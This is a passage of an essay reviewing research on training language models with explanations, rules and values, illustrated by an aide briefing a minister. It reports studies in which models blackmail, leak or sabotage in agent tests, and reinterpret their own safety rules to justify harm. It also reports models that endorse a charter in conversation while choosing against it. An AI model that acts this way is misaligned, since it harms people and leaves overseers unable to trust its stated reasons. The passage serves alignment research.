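Most of this training is still imitation, but the examples include an explanation. The extra instructions in Anthropic's examples were privileged information, but they were the same for every example in a set, and Zhu and colleagues found that shared rules can transfer.

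An explanation might not help, because a learner could copy it just as it copies the behavior. Suppose Mara had begun each briefing with a line like "You are negotiating, so here is the full file." Every recorded trip abroad was a negotiation, so a learner that looked only for flights could have predicted her explanations as perfectly as her choices. On the day of the state funeral, it would write that the minister was negotiating and attach two hundred pages on trade.

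A language model has an advantage here because its training text already covered negotiations and funerals. Writing that a funeral is a negotiation would contradict much of what it learned from that text. An explanation may help by connecting the example to what the model has learned, making it easier to predict the text by working out the purpose of the trip than by looking for a flight. If so, explanations should help least where a model has learned little about the subject, or where the expert can only cite the "look of the baby."

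Explanations can also make the imitation gap harder to see. Suppose the informed aide begins some notes with "Since you are seeing reporters." A perfect clone that can't hear the chief of staff's phone call will write this on 60 percent of days, whatever the minister is doing. Its guess comes with an invented reason, much as some students of informed teachers referred to a "given solution" that they had not been given. A general explanation, such as that the right briefing depends on the minister's purpose, avoids this because it teaches the learner that it needs to know the purpose. A capable model might then conclude that it should ask.

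None of these experiments tested that. The tests of agents measured whether a model avoided blackmail, leaks and sabotage, and a model could pass all of them by doing nothing. The right conduct was also much the same each time, whereas a helper has to do different things for different people. The advice conversations served mainly as training material, and the researchers judged the resulting model by its misconduct, not by the quality of its advice. The closest evidence about helpfulness is *Mind2Dialogue*, where students may have learned to attend to the user by copying a teacher instructed to do so.

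The cheese experiment suggests a better test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same briefings, all of which fit both the flight and the purpose of the trip. One copy would first read documents explaining that briefings should suit the minister's purpose, and the other would first read equally long documents on something else. The researchers would then have both copies prepare her for the funeral and respond to a request so vague that a good helper would ask what it was for.

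### When the examples and the explanation disagree

Real demonstrations contain mistakes, so a learner may read one reason and then see examples that contradict it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who shared work among qualified crews, following a charter that never mentions cost. Others read about dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments that fit both motives.

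When the two motives later favored different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time if it had been trained on documents about saving money. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, with ones that contradicted the documents. The rate of following the charter fell to 13 percent and the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell to 46 percent, despite the documents' 190 million tokens of explanation.

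This result is less alarming than it looks, because the examples gave the learner some reason to change its mind. Always choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fits only 8,028. Like the day of the state funeral, the 164 exceptions were the only cases that distinguished the two motives. A newcomer who had read that briefings should serve the minister's purpose, but saw the experienced aide ignore that purpose every time it mattered, might also conclude that the memo was only for show. But a developer may have included those examples by accident, and a learner can't tell whether a demonstration is a mistake or shows what the developer really wants.

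Baines and colleagues also tested whether models could learn rules from documents without demonstrations. The documents included all seven clauses of the charter, but the demonstrations covered only five. On the other two, reading the documents raised correct choices from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a similar test with an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

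These cases are hard to teach through reasons, because many of the rules had no reasons that a model could work from. Nobody can deduce from a program's purpose that each line should end with two semicolons. The charter is also mostly a procedure, with a long list of tie-breakers. By contrast, a newcomer who understands the negotiation could work out a rule such as "don't bring up the port lease in front of its owners" without being told.

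Researchers also disagree about how long the lessons last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one model on about 230,000 documents describing fictional AIs that behaved well, including why they had rejected the alternative, and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, the two behaved about equally well as agents, and about as well as a model trained on neither set. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a small Llama model learned compassion for animals from documents, but its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

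The later training may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it reinforced what the documents had taught. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model never practiced what it had read. Li and colleagues had also found that documents achieve much less without demonstrations. The two companies also used different kinds of documents, but an explanation seems to last better when the learner later uses it.

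### Should the explanation be a rule or a value?

A developer who writes explanations has to decide how much to rely on rules. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment in Claude's constitution, though they also set a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit instructions. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and sets defaults that some of these parties can change. But it also tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, which takes judgment. Both documents therefore use rules and judgment, and differ mainly in how much they rely on each.

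Li and colleagues compared three invented specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third, about as long as the second, divided each rule into many detailed ones. All three supplied equal amounts of training text. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, which gives some support to developers who prefer detailed rules.

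Explained values were better than detailed rules at preventing one kind of error, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. With the bare rules, this happened in 20 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6 percent for Qwen3-32B. Detailed rules reduced the rates to 12 and 2 percent, and explained values reduced them to 2 and 0 percent. A learner that knows what a rule is for can more easily tell when it is misusing the rule. An aide told only to protect the minister's time might use this as an excuse never to ask her anything, but the excuse fails if the aide also knows that she wants the time to prepare well.

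### Are the stated reasons the ones that guide action?

People often give sincere but wrong explanations for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people favored the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had mattered. We would expect this if, as Turner argues, people compose such explanations for an audience.

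A mistaken explanation can still be useful for teaching. If a nurse says she noticed a baby's color when she actually responded to its breathing, a novice who watches for color changes may still detect the disease, as long as color is a reliable sign of it. Researchers can check whether color is reliable by tracking what happens to the babies. The aide's reasons are harder to check.

After training, a model can endorse rules that it doesn't follow. After the 164 contrary examples, Baines and colleagues' model mostly ignored the charter when assigning crews. But in conversation it still showed knowledge of the charter, endorsed it, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as the model that followed the charter. In another experiment, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down the crews, then chose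 the cheapest. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Kutasov and colleagues found that, across their experimental models, those that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the models had not merely memorized the text. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently learn to describe a character well without fully taking it on.

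Asking the model for its reasons is therefore a weak test of whether it uses them. Baines and colleagues ran a stronger test by raising the price of the crew that the charter favored and leaving everything else unchanged. Since the charter doesn't mention cost, a model that follows it should make the same choice at any price. The model trained only on assignments fitting both motives did. The one that had seen the contrary examples followed the charter less and less as the price rose, even though its stated preference was still for rules over profit.
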